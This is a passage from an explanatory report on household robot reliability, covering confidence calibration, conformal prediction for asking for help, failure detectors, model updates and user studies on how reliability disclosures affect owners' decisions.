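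The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply it to software agents, but the calculation is the same for robots. Testers sort the attempts into groups with similar reported confidence. In each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of attempts that succeeded. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

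ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*s* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of attempts in a group, *N* the total number, *s* the group's success rate and *c* its average confidence.

Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence before each of 60 attempts and completes 42 of them, or 70%, a gap of 20 points. Before each of another 40 attempts it reports 50% confidence, and it completes 20, so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the attempts gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points.

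A gap of 20 percentage points can reverse a decision. With the payoffs from the table-clearing experiment, letting the robot carry a wine glass gains an average of 1.8 points at a 90% success rate but loses 0.6 at 70%. An owner who believed this robot's estimate would let it carry the glasses and lose points on average, through no error of her own.

Estimates with a small calibration error aren't necessarily useful, though. The *SLA* model was good with the drawer and bad with the stove. If it had reported its 60% average before every attempt at either job, its calibration error would have been zero, but its owner couldn't have told from the estimates which job to supervise.

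Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. The squared-gap score used earlier for people's predictions reflects both properties, and lower scores are better. A robot that always reported 60% confidence would score 0.24 on the drawer and the stove, and one that reported the true success rate for each would score 0.10.

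### Where a robot model's confidence comes from

Most robot foundation models do not estimate their chance of success, so researchers have to infer confidence from their other outputs. OpenVLA, for example, describes each movement with seven numbers and picks each number from 256 possible values, giving every value a probability. These probabilities show how strongly the model favours a movement for the next fraction of a second, not how likely the robot is to finish the job, which is what its owner cares about. The model can give nearly all the probability to a movement that will break a glass, or divide it between two routes around a mug that would both work.

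The π0 models do not produce these probabilities, because they turn random noise into a smooth sequence of movements. One workaround is to run the model several times on the same camera images and measure how much the planned movements differ. This is slower and can miss mistakes the model makes every time.

Zollo and Zemel tested several models on simulated tasks and found their confidence miscalibrated. More capable models were not worse calibrated, so developers need not trade capability for calibration. The models' confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress, but an owner may want to know whether the robot will fail before she leaves the room.

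The paper proposes two corrections that take little computation. A prompt ensemble rewords the instruction in several ways and averages the resulting confidence, which improved calibration in the paper's tests. It would help less in cases like the air fryer, where one wording nearly always fails and another nearly always works, because the average matches neither wording's success rate. Action-wise Platt scaling uses past attempts to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into observed success rates, with a separate curve for each of the numbers that make up a movement. A curve fitted in one kitchen may be wrong in another.

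Calibration may not improve by itself as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two sets of software tasks and found that reliability, which includes how well an agent predicts its own failures, had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Those agents edit files and call web services, so robots may turn out differently, but the result is a good reason to ask for calibration measurements as well as success rates with each new model.

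### How a robot can decide to ask for help

A robot can tell that it should ask a question without knowing its exact chance of success. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for doing this in robots that use a language model to choose their next action. In the best-known example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's rough scores into a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

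It works as follows, with a target of 90% and invented numbers:

1. Developers collect 19 requests from settings like those where the robot will work, and a person marks the right action for each.
2. For every request, the language model lists possible actions, including "none of these", and gives each a probability. The developers record the probability it gave to the right one.
3. They rank these 19 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 18th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.20.
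4. When a new request arrives, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.20.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

For "put the milk away", the model might give 0.92 to the fridge and 0.05 to the cupboard, so the robot goes to the fridge. For the bowl, it might give 0.48 to the plastic one and 0.41 to the metal one. Both scores pass the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl the owner means.

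The guarantee holds because, if the new request is of the same kind as the other 19, the probability of its right action is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it lands in one of the last two places, which happens two times in 20. In general, with *n* requests and an accepted error rate *ε*, the threshold is the probability ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*) from the top, rounded up to a whole place.

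This method works even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. If they are poor, the threshold drops, more actions pass it, and the robot asks more often. A robot could meet any success target by asking about everything, so a fair report has to give the number of questions along with the success rate. For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences because the chances of error at each step add up.

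Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce how many questions robots ask. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the language model look up reasoning about similar past requests before it scores the options, so it can better distinguish ambiguous requests from those that are merely hard for it. *Explore Until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to a robot that answers questions about a building, such as whether the stove is on. When several answers remain plausible, the robot goes and looks. In a home, looking seems better than asking whenever it is safe, because it does not interrupt anyone.

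### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only the robot's choice of action, not its execution. If a robot chooses correctly 90% of the time and then succeeds in folding the towels 62% of the time, it gets the job right about 56% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly.

The 90% figure is also an average over all requests. If 5% of a household's requests concern the stove, a robot could leave the right action off its list for all of them and still reach 90% overall by including it for 95% of the other requests. An owner therefore can't tell from the average which tasks to leave unsupervised.

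The counting argument requires new requests to resemble the old ones, so it may no longer hold when the robot moves to a new home. For example, the developers might have collected their 19 requests in kitchens with one set of plain bowls, while the robot now works for someone who owns enamelled metal bowls that look like china. If the right action falls below 0.20 in 30% of her requests, the robot's lists will contain it only 70% of the time. The robot won't necessarily ask more questions to compensate, because the model may assign as much confidence to the wrong bowl as it used to assign to the right one.

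Testing in many homes helps, but the number of homes limits the guarantee. Attempts in the same home share its furniture and lighting, so 140 attempts in 30 homes are not 140 independent pieces of evidence. If each home supplies one score, 30 homes can support a guarantee of at most 30/31, or about 97%, for the next home. Even that holds only if the next home comes from the same pool as the tested ones, so tests in Bay Area rentals would not support a guarantee for a flat in Naples.

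Developers could instead recalibrate the robot in each home. The formula requires at least nine requests with known right answers for a 90% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. A family could answer nine in an afternoon but is unlikely to answer 999 about a stove, so conformal prediction can't practically provide a 99.9% guarantee for the tasks where the owner most needs it.

A robot can also adjust its threshold continually. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a robot arm that learns from a person's intermittent feedback. When the person's behaviour changes, the arm's measured uncertainty rises and it asks for more help. However, the guarantee becomes a long-run average, so the robot may be wrong more often than promised for a while after each change, which in a home would include the first days.

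### Detecting a failure that has already begun

Asking before acting doesn't help when a robot picks the right bowl but grips it badly. To catch such failures, developers add a failure detector, a separate program that watches the robot while it works and raises an alarm.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combined two detectors because robots fail in different ways. One compares successive movement plans and flags them when they become erratic. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing, which can catch a robot that moves steadily but does the wrong thing. Together they detected 18% more failures than either did alone.

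Two failure detectors from 2025 differ mainly in the training examples they need. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues train theirs only on successful attempts and treat anything too unusual as a possible failure. Developers therefore don't have to cause failures to collect examples, but an unfamiliar kitchen could trigger false alarms. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues train a small network on the robot model's internal activity during successes and failures from several tasks. They tested it on OpenVLA and two π0 models, including on tasks the detector had not seen, and conclude that the models' internal activity contains general signs of success and failure. If this also holds in homes, it would be important because no developer can collect failures for every chore in every house.

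Both teams set the alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful attempts. This guarantees a limit on how often a successful attempt triggers a false alarm, but it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

An owner also needs to know how often an alarm is right. For a detector that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts, that depends on how often the robot fails.

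| Robot's success rate | Real alarms per 1,000 attempts | False alarms per 1,000 attempts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (as with the toys) | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 99% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The detector is the same in every row, but with the best robot, 11 of every 12 alarms are false. Parasuraman and Riley blamed false alarms for much of the disuse of older automation. A detector that works well on today's robots could cause the same problem on better ones unless its false alarm rate also falls.

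A failure warning helps a household only if it comes while somebody can still prevent the harm, and that deadline differs for every chore. A glass that slips off a 75-centimetre table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, and π0.7 recomputes its movements only two or three times a second. An alarm raised when the glass slips is too late for a person in the next room to act on. A useful detector would have to detect the poor grip before the robot lifted the glass, and the robot would have to stop by itself. If a stove is left on, a warning several minutes late may still be soon enough. Researchers usually report how early in an attempt their detector reacts, rather than whether it reacts in time to prevent the harm.

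Pagliarani and colleagues propose a stricter rule for contact with people, in which the robot plans for a bad case instead of the expected one. Suppose the safe limit for a push against someone's arm is 100 newtons and the robot expects to exert 60, leaving a 40% margin. If there is a one-in-20 chance that the force will exceed 110 newtons, the margin in that bad case is negative, and the robot should switch to a safer action. They would check the predictions against trials to make sure the real margin falls below the predicted bad-case margin no more often than stated. They also want to test whether the robot stops being cautious once its uncertainty has gone. The proposal is untested, but it addresses the objection that averages are a poor guide to rare injuries.

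### After an update

Each measurement in this section applies to one version of one model. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that the company Generalist raised the average success rate on several simple tasks from 64% to 99% between one model and the next. Suppose an owner has watched the older model succeed in 64 of 100 attempts, and then sees the new one succeed 20 times in a row. If she pools all 120 attempts, she will estimate the new model's success rate at 70%, and she will keep doing jobs herself that the robot would now almost always complete.

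A bad update is more dangerous. Suppose a robot has succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts and an update reduces its success rate to 60%. After ten more attempts, a user who pools all the attempts will typically still estimate its success rate at about 95%. She has seen four failures in ten, but after even two months of reliable service they look like bad luck. She should start counting again with each version, which requires knowing that the version has changed.

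The owner of a household robot may not know when the model controlling it has changed. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that runs the company's models on remote servers for developers of many kinds of robot, and says the company can update the models rapidly. A household robot built on a service like this could start behaving differently even though nothing in the house has changed.

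Published tests suggest how far performance on one task could fall while the average rises. In *Look Before Acting*, a model called QwenVLA-OFT had a slightly higher average than π0.5 over ten simulated tasks. It put a phone on its base in 65% of attempts, compared with 5% for π0.5, but swept dirt into a dustpan in only 15%, compared with 75%. These are rival models, not successive versions of one, but a company that switched from π0.5 to QwenVLA-OFT could truthfully announce an improvement to customers whose robots were about to get worse at sweeping.

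Updates also invalidate the safeguards. A threshold of 0.20 depends on how the old model spread its probabilities, and a detector that reads a model's internal activity was trained on the old model's patterns. Both need new calibration data before anyone can rely on them again. Before release, developers could at least run the old and new versions on a fixed set of tasks and look for tasks where the new version does worse.

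### Fluent speech and manual skill

An owner might hope to judge the new version of their robot by talking to it. A few years ago this would not have worked, because chatbots could explain how to fold a towel but hardly any robot could fold one. Skill with language and skill at physical tasks are less separate now. Playground ranks two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, above every model designed specifically for robots.

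But skill with words and skill with objects still improve at different times. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, while language models improved enormously, and then found rapid progress in the next three months. Practice can also improve how well a model performs a task, even though the model could describe the task just as fluently beforehand. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model controls a simulated humanoid and gets five practice rounds per task, then attempts ten new scenes with only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

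Owners most need help judging which chores a robot can do reliably, and this is where the robot's speech is least informative. A robot that succeeds 100% of the time with the fridge door and 5% of the time with the phone can talk about both equally fluently. Its speech may even come from a different model than the one that moves its arms. A robot's statement that it is 90% sure is credible only if someone has compared such statements with the robot's actual results.

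## Experiments on telling people how reliable a robot is

An honest estimate of a robot's chance of success helps the owner only if it leads her to act differently when the robot is about to fail than when it is about to succeed. Some disclosures only shift trust, so that people rely on the robot more in every case or less in every case. Others improve people's discrimination, meaning the gap between how often they accept the robot's correct actions and how often they accept its wrong ones.

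A notice that helps an owner tell good attempts from bad ones can earn her many more points than one that only makes her more cautious. In the table-clearing experiment, a success with a wine glass gained 3 points and a breakage lost 9. With a robot that would succeed with 80 glasses out of 100, an owner who never steps in gains 80 × 3 − 20 × 9 = 60 points. A notice that robots make mistakes might lead her to stop half of the good attempts and half of the bad ones, which would cut her gain to 30. A notice that led her to stop 15 of the 20 bad attempts and only five of the good ones would raise it to 75 × 3 − 5 × 9 = 180. Both notices would probably lower her score on a trust questionnaire.

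### Success rates from real robots

The most obvious thing to tell an owner is the robot's success rate. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested how non-roboticists use success rates. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or kept failing a check that they had read the information. The material came from published tests of three models on 16 kitchen tasks, such as closing an oven door, lifting the lid off a pan and moving a carrot from the sink to a plate.

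Before each task, participants saw a picture of the robot ready to start and up to four kinds of information. For a request to put a bottle of green tea in the fridge door, these were:

- an estimated success rate (the robot expects to succeed one time in five)
- an estimated failure (it may try to pick up something other than the tea)
- a past success rate on a similar task (it put a can of soup in the fridge four times out of five)
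- a past failure on that similar task (it grasped the can but then stopped)

Each person saw all 16 combinations of these, from none to all four, with a different task for each. They rated their confidence in the robot and their comfort with it, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing.

Sheidlower and colleagues presented the real success rate for each task as the robot's own estimate, and chose the video at random so that it showed a success with that same probability. The experiment therefore tests a robot whose estimates are perfectly calibrated. Real robots' estimates would be worse, since *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that the raw confidence of robot foundation models is poorly calibrated.

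Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and even with it they were right only 61.9% of the time. Someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time, because that was the average success rate. Someone who predicted success when the estimate was above 50%, and failure otherwise, would have been right about 76% of the time.

However, the researchers inferred participants' predictions from their responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task". They counted agreement as predicting success and every other answer, including a neutral one, as predicting failure. A person who reads 70% may well expect a success without feeling confident of it, and one participant said that estimates below 70% "felt iffy". This method would have marked 67% of answers correct if everyone had agreed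 only at 80% or above, and 40% if everyone had agreed only at 100%. A minority with very strict standards could therefore have lowered the result, and 61.9% probably understates how well people used the number. But the result provides no evidence that people given an honest success rate do better than people who always expect the robot to succeed.

The past success rate on a similar task was the most popular kind of information, and 84% of participants rated it useful, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it. Three members of the researchers' lab had matched each task with the one that needed the most similar skills. But the robot that put soup in the fridge 80% of the time put tea in the fridge only 20% of the time. Closing an oven door (80%) was matched with pushing down a toaster lever (20%), which a different model had performed. Across the 16 tasks, a person who expected each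 one to go the way its match usually went would have been right only 49% of the time. As with the tap and the stove, the tasks looked alike to a person but were not alike for the robot.

All four kinds of information made people feel better able to assess the robot, including the kinds that did not improve their predictions. A company that asked customers whether they felt well informed would wrongly conclude that all four improved predictions.

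Most participants rated descriptions of failures useful (63% for estimated failures and 71% for past ones), but the descriptions did not make people more comfortable with the robot, although Sheidlower and colleagues had expected comfort to rise with more information. Calibration doesn't require it to rise, and learning that a robot may knock over a plate is not reassuring. A failure description can, however, help the owner judge *L*, the loss if the robot fails. The robot succeeded 80% of the time both at closing the oven and at lifting the pan lid. When it failed with the oven, the door stayed open, but when it failed with the lid, it dropped the lid back and shook the pan, which could be dangerous if the pan held hot soup. A sensible owner who knew this would watch the robot more closely when it lifts the lid, but an experiment that only counts correct predictions can't detect that benefit.

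Higher success rates made people more comfortable with the robot doing the task at home and more willing to say they would trust it to work alone. Comfort rose for the tasks the robot was good at, which is better than a rise across all tasks. But participants had nothing at stake, and none of them had to decide whether to stop a robot.

Sheidlower and colleagues also asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a real robot arm try to put soup cans on a shelf and sometimes fail. Like the online participants, they found all four kinds of information useful, but their worries were more concrete. One imagined a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. The lobby participants made no predictions, so this part of the study does not show whether people use a success rate better when the robot is in front of them.

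Many of the success rates in the experiment came from only five attempts, and four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The imprecision did not mislead participants, because the videos they watched followed the stated rate exactly, but it could mislead an owner relying on the robot in a kitchen.

### Showing people the moments that matter

A single percentage doesn't tell an owner when to pay attention. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people how a robot acts at the few moments when its choice matters most. Their method works on a policy, the trained rule that turns each situation into an action. For every action available in a situation, the model estimates *Q*, the total reward it can expect afterwards. A situation is critical if

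best *Q* − average *Q* > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that the developers choose. On an empty road, for example, the best steering movement might be worth 10 and the average one 9.8, so the choice hardly matters. If the car in front brakes hard, the best movement might still be worth 10 but the average one −20, and a gap of 30 marks the moment as critical.

A person who sees a set of these moments can look for three kinds of error. The robot may do the wrong thing at an important moment or treat an unimportant moment as critical, or the set may lack an important moment because the robot has not learned that it matters.

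Huang and colleagues first tested whether people notice such errors in the video game Pong. They split 72 people into six groups. One group read only that the policy wins 95% of the time, and the others saw sets of moments that were either correct or contained one error. Everyone then looked at six situations and said whether they would take control.

People who saw the policy make a wrong move trusted it much less and took over more often. They did so even in a situation where the choice hardly mattered, so part of the effect was a general loss of trust. When moments were missing, people did not rate the policy significantly lower and took over only slightly more often, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.11). This would be a serious weakness at home, where an owner would probably notice a clip of the robot dropping a glass but might not notice that no clip shows it near a hot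 pan.

Correct information did not eliminate undertrust either. Almost half of the people who had seen the policy handle the important moments correctly still said they would take over in similar moments.

The second experiment compared two policies for driving a simulated car on a motorway, one of which had trained for longer. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 steps and once every 640, but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical moments from each policy, a minute of each policy driving, or each policy in randomly chosen situations. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of traffic situations.

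Only the people who had seen critical moments were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They were also less likely to take over in general. Seeing critical moments therefore made people rely on the policies more and distinguish between them better, while a minute of ordinary driving did not do both. The people who had seen critical moments also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant.

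This is good evidence that people could tell the better driving policy from the worse one, but weaker evidence that they would have intervened at the right time, because the take-overs were hypothetical and the main test combined seven situations, including some the worse policy could handle.

The method may be difficult to apply to household robots. Huang and colleagues trained their policies to act randomly when the choice made little difference, which helped critical moments stand out. But a robot foundation model trained by copying recordings may strongly favour one movement just because every recording contains it. The method also takes the viewer a lot of work, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. She has to know the task well and guess what the robot would do in situations she hasn't seen. Most owners know enough about carrying glasses to do this, but they may not want to study ten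 clips for every chore.

### Confidence displays

A robot can also report its confidence in the particular job it is about to do. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 people online. Each person guided a simulated robot across a grid that was mostly hidden from view. Debris could push the robot off course, and falling into a crater ended the task. People could steer or let the robot drive, and switch at any time. They lost 0.1 points for each move they steered, 3 points for giving up and 5 for a crash.

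Before some of the tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". One group got reports based on 100 simulated runs of that course, while the other got reports that the computer picked at random.

People crashed significantly less often with genuine reports than with no report. They steered more after a "bad" report and left more of the driving to the robot after a "good" one. They also gave up more often, which was sometimes sensible because steering for 30 moves carried the same penalty as giving up. Their ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but not significantly. The reports improved decisions without making people trust the robot much more, which is what such reports should do when the robot has not improved.

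But people also tended to follow the random reports. They had no easy way to discover that these were worthless. Conlon and colleagues conclude that a robot's self-assessment has to be accurate. An overconfident robot could therefore be more dangerous with a confidence display than without one.

Earlier work on the same kind of report had similar results. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a simulated delivery task in which supervisors who received reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the robot's planning completed more deliveries than other groups, though they trusted the robot only slightly more. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021) summarises another experiment, in which people operating a robot remotely divided control with it more sensibly when it indicated its confidence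 in its sensors, but their trust did not change.

An estimate made before the robot starts can go out of date if someone moves a chair. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a robot that recalculates its confidence when events differ from its predictions. The researchers ran this on a real robot and showed a human supervisor using it, but they did not test whether it helped people make better decisions.

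Alhaji and colleagues tested spoken feedback with 32 people who wore mixed-reality headsets and worked with a virtual robot to take apart car batteries. The robot's feedback preserved people's trust when they had reason to expect a failure, but made no difference when the robot was reliable. Continuing to trust a robot that fails can be reasonable, rather than overtrust, if the robot warns of its failures. When it gives no warning, people have more reason to rely on it than on a robot whose failures come as a surprise. The experiment didn't measure whether people stepped in after a warning and held back otherwise, so it doesn't show that they understood this.

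A confidence display can also change people's trust even when its numbers are made up. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 26 people cross a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. In half of the trials, a screen on the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In the others, the car expressed high or low confidence through its movement, by slowing, speeding up and slowing again. People trusted the car more and felt safer when it expressed high confidence, although the percentages did not come from a real system and the car stopped every time. The experiment therefore can't show whether a confidence display would help people avoid a car that was not going to stop.

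In the interviews, four of the 26 people thought the percentage was the car's battery level. One person said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, as the designers would want, but another did not feel safe even at 95%. An owner who sees "80%" on a robot could also mistake it for the battery level or distrust the robot despite a high number, so the display should state what the robot has an 80% chance of doing.

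A robot's stated confidence may matter less when little is at stake. Luo and colleagues cite work in which confidence displays made delivery robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot arm highly whatever confidence it expressed. They suggest that pedestrians respond more strongly to a car's stated confidence because a car can hurt them. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in many other ways. In the online study of medicine reminders, the health robot that explained its records did not significantly change which time people chose either.

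### Robots that admit what they can't do

Some of a robot's limitations are certain and don't need a percentage. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, analysed answers from 364 people who had watched a 90-second video of a robot guiding a visitor around a building. The robot couldn't press the lift buttons, so it asked the visitor to do it. In some versions it explained, "I can't quite reach the buttons", and in others it only asked.

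The admission made the request much clearer. People rated the request's ambiguity at 1.87 out of 7 with the admission and 3.52 without it. They also liked the robot more (3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.24) and were slightly more willing to use it (4.57 out of 7, compared with 4.26). Their trust in its competence and its honesty did not change significantly.

The robot that admitted its limitations was also friendlier. In the lift it added "good thing you're here to do that for me", so people may have liked it partly for the compliment rather than for its honesty. Liking the robot more, rather than understanding it better, accounted for people's increased willingness to use it. An admission that makes a robot charming could therefore increase reliance on it for jobs it does badly. The experiment included no such jobs, so it provides no evidence on whether admissions help people distinguish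 them from jobs the robot does well.

A stated limitation can be more precise than a confidence score. An owner who is told "This robot can't lift a full saucepan" knows exactly when to step in. But a 90-second video can't test whether she will remember this three weeks later, when the robot reaches for the saucepan.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest going further, with structured first sessions in which new owners see the robot reach its limits before they use it unsupervised. They cite evidence that low expectations lead to less disappointment than overselling. They also want manufacturers to agree on standard signals for what a robot can and can't do, like traffic signs, so that people don't have to learn a new set for every robot. Both ideas are sensible, but neither has been tested in an experiment. What owners learn in a first session could be outdated after an update, and Pagliarani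 and colleagues worry that people may grow more confident after many uneventful handovers while the robot's hardware wears out.

### Do warnings help people reject mistakes?

Experiments with robots and vehicles seldom measure separately how often people accept correct actions and how often they accept wrong ones. Some experiments with AI systems on a screen do, and the clearest is by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a person tells an AI model which puzzle pieces to place. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the model can see the pieces. An owner who calls out instructions to a robot in the next room has a similar problem. Participants judged whether the model had picked the right piece and whether they would accept its move.

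| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| A precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with doubt expressed only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
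| The usual message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the usual message, people could not tell correct moves from wrong ones. A precise description of the piece reduced their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely changed their acceptance of correct ones. The description worked without an estimate of confidence because it gave people enough information to notice when the model had picked up the wrong piece.

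Expressing doubt about wrong moves helped even more, about as much as seeing the board, but the researchers used their own knowledge of which moves were wrong to decide when to express it. When they based the warnings on the model's uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 flagged moves were correct, and people's acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. People also accepted slightly more of the mistakes that carried no warning (62%, compared with 56%), perhaps because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance. These detailed comparisons are uncertain. Overall, people distinguished correct moves from mistakes less well than with the description alone, though the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that warnings based on the model's uncertainty helped.

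For a robot more reliable than the model in this experiment, which was right about only 36% of the moves, poorly targeted doubt could do more harm than good. Suppose a robot handles 900 of every 1,000 wine glasses correctly, and people react to its messages as they did in the experiment. Compared with the usual message, doubt based on the model's own uncertainty would prevent about 28 breakages, saving 252 points at 9 each, but would also stop about 170 attempts that would have succeeded, losing 510 points at 3 each. Well-targeted doubt would prevent about 42 breakages, saving 378 points, and stop only 48 successful attempts, losing 144 points.

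In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) found a similar benefit from tone of voice. In their simulation, 98 students identified ships through a submarine's periscope with advice from an automated assistant that was right half the time. For some students, the assistant's voice fell when its advice was correct and rose, as in a question, on whichever part was wrong. These students became better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Students who heard the same rises and falls at random did not improve, although they found that voice just as humanlike as the meaningful one. Giving the assistant a humanlike face made no difference.

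A rising tone would suit a household robot, because an owner can hear it without looking up. But the tone in the experiment was never wrong, so a real robot would probably do less well. The experiment also suggests that a lively voice that conveys no information does little to improve calibration, at least when people quickly find out how unreliable the advice is.

More realistic signals can also work. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an image-recognition system that learned to estimate its own accuracy and ask for human help. People relied on it less when it was wrong and more when it was right, and team performance improved. Trust rose by 34% in one round of experiments and 52% in another. Some of the improvement may have come from the requests for help, because people no longer had to decide when to step in.

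People who get better at judging when to rely on a system may not get better results. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people sensibly accepted more of an AI system's high-confidence recommendations, but the joint decisions were no better because people struggled with the same cases as the system. This should be less of a problem with chores that owners can easily do themselves.

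### An example notice

The table below shows a notice that an app might display before a robot carries wine glasses from the table to the kitchen counter. The numbers are invented, and the notice is based on the experiments rather than on what the law requires companies to tell buyers.

| Line in the notice | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| "About 8 in 10 wine glasses arrive unbroken." | Partial. An honest estimate improved predictions (Sheidlower and colleagues), and genuine confidence reports reduced crashes in a simulation (Conlon and colleagues). Naming the outcome avoids confusion with the battery level. |
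| "Result of 40 successes in 50 attempts in other homes, with the current software." | None for its effect on decisions. Many participants said they preferred real data. |
| "Most common failure: the glass slips as the arm turns." | People value this, but no experiment here tested whether they supervise better. |
| "Watch three clips: gripping the stem, passing the table edge, setting the glass down." | Partial. Critical moments helped people tell a better driving policy from a worse one (Huang and colleagues). |
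| "Next: the tall glass beside the jug." | Good, but only on a screen. Precise descriptions helped people reject wrong moves (Poelitz and colleagues). |
| "This glass is wet. Stay close." | Good on a screen if the warnings are accurate. Badly aimed warnings may do harm. |
| "The robot can't carry full glasses." | Stated limitations made requests clearer and the robot more likeable (Cameron and colleagues). Their effect on misuse is unknown. |
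| "Carry the glass yourself if breaking it would cost you more than four times what the help is worth." | None. This follows from the break-even formula at a success rate of 80%. |

An owner who reads only the first line would not know how uncertain the test result is. Forty successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 66% to 90%. The break-even rate for the wine glass is 75%, so the result favours letting the robot carry the glass but doesn't settle the question. A company could print the range instead, but it would first need to check that people understand it.

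The notice leaves out how well the robot carries mugs, although owners would probably like to know. This is because, in the kitchen tasks that Sheidlower and colleagues used, success at one task predicted success at a similar task less accurately than a coin toss would.

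## Experiments on how a robot behaves before and after a failure

Most of the time, an owner will judge the robot by watching how it moves and what it does when something goes wrong, since she won't read a notice every time it picks up a glass. Researchers have studied both, but they have usually asked whether people trust the robot more afterwards, and less often whether people get better at deciding when to rely on it.

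### Movements that reveal the robot's goal

Pagliarani and colleagues call a movement predictable if someone who knows the robot's goal would expect it, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. Suppose a robot is picking up a wine glass that stands next to a mug. If it reaches straight for the glass, it moves as people expect, but they can't tell which object it is reaching for until its hand is almost there. If its hand swings out to the glass's side, away from the mug, they can tell sooner, but the detour looks odd.

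Pagliarani and colleagues score legibility by averaging the probability that an observer would give to the robot's real goal at each moment, with more weight on the early moments. For example, suppose there are four moments with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. During the straight reach, an observer might put the chance that the robot is reaching for the glass at 50%, 50%, 60% and 95%, which gives a score of 57%. During the wide reach, the figures might be 60%, 80%, 95% and 99%, which gives a score of 77%.

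Legible movement gives an owner more time to step in, but she still has to judge whether she should. If she knows that the robot often breaks glasses, she can pick up the glass herself and leave the mug to the robot. If she wrongly believes it is good with glasses, she will let it continue even when she can see what it is about to do. Pagliarani and colleagues proposed a framework but ran no experiment, so they don't establish how much early signs improve people's decisions.

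They also suggest estimating predictability partly from interventions, so that movements people usually allow to continue count as more predictable. They have not yet tested this, and it could make people's trust less well calibrated. Someone may take the glass because she foresaw that the robot would drop it. Developers who tuned a robot's movements to avoid interventions might make it look assured just before it breaks something.

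### Hesitation and requests for help

A robot's pause is harder to interpret than its reach. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a hesitating robot may be cautious, giving way to someone, changing its plan or failing. In the robot-training experiment, remote supervisors tended to step in when the robot stalled, and many of their corrections were no better than what the robot was about to do.

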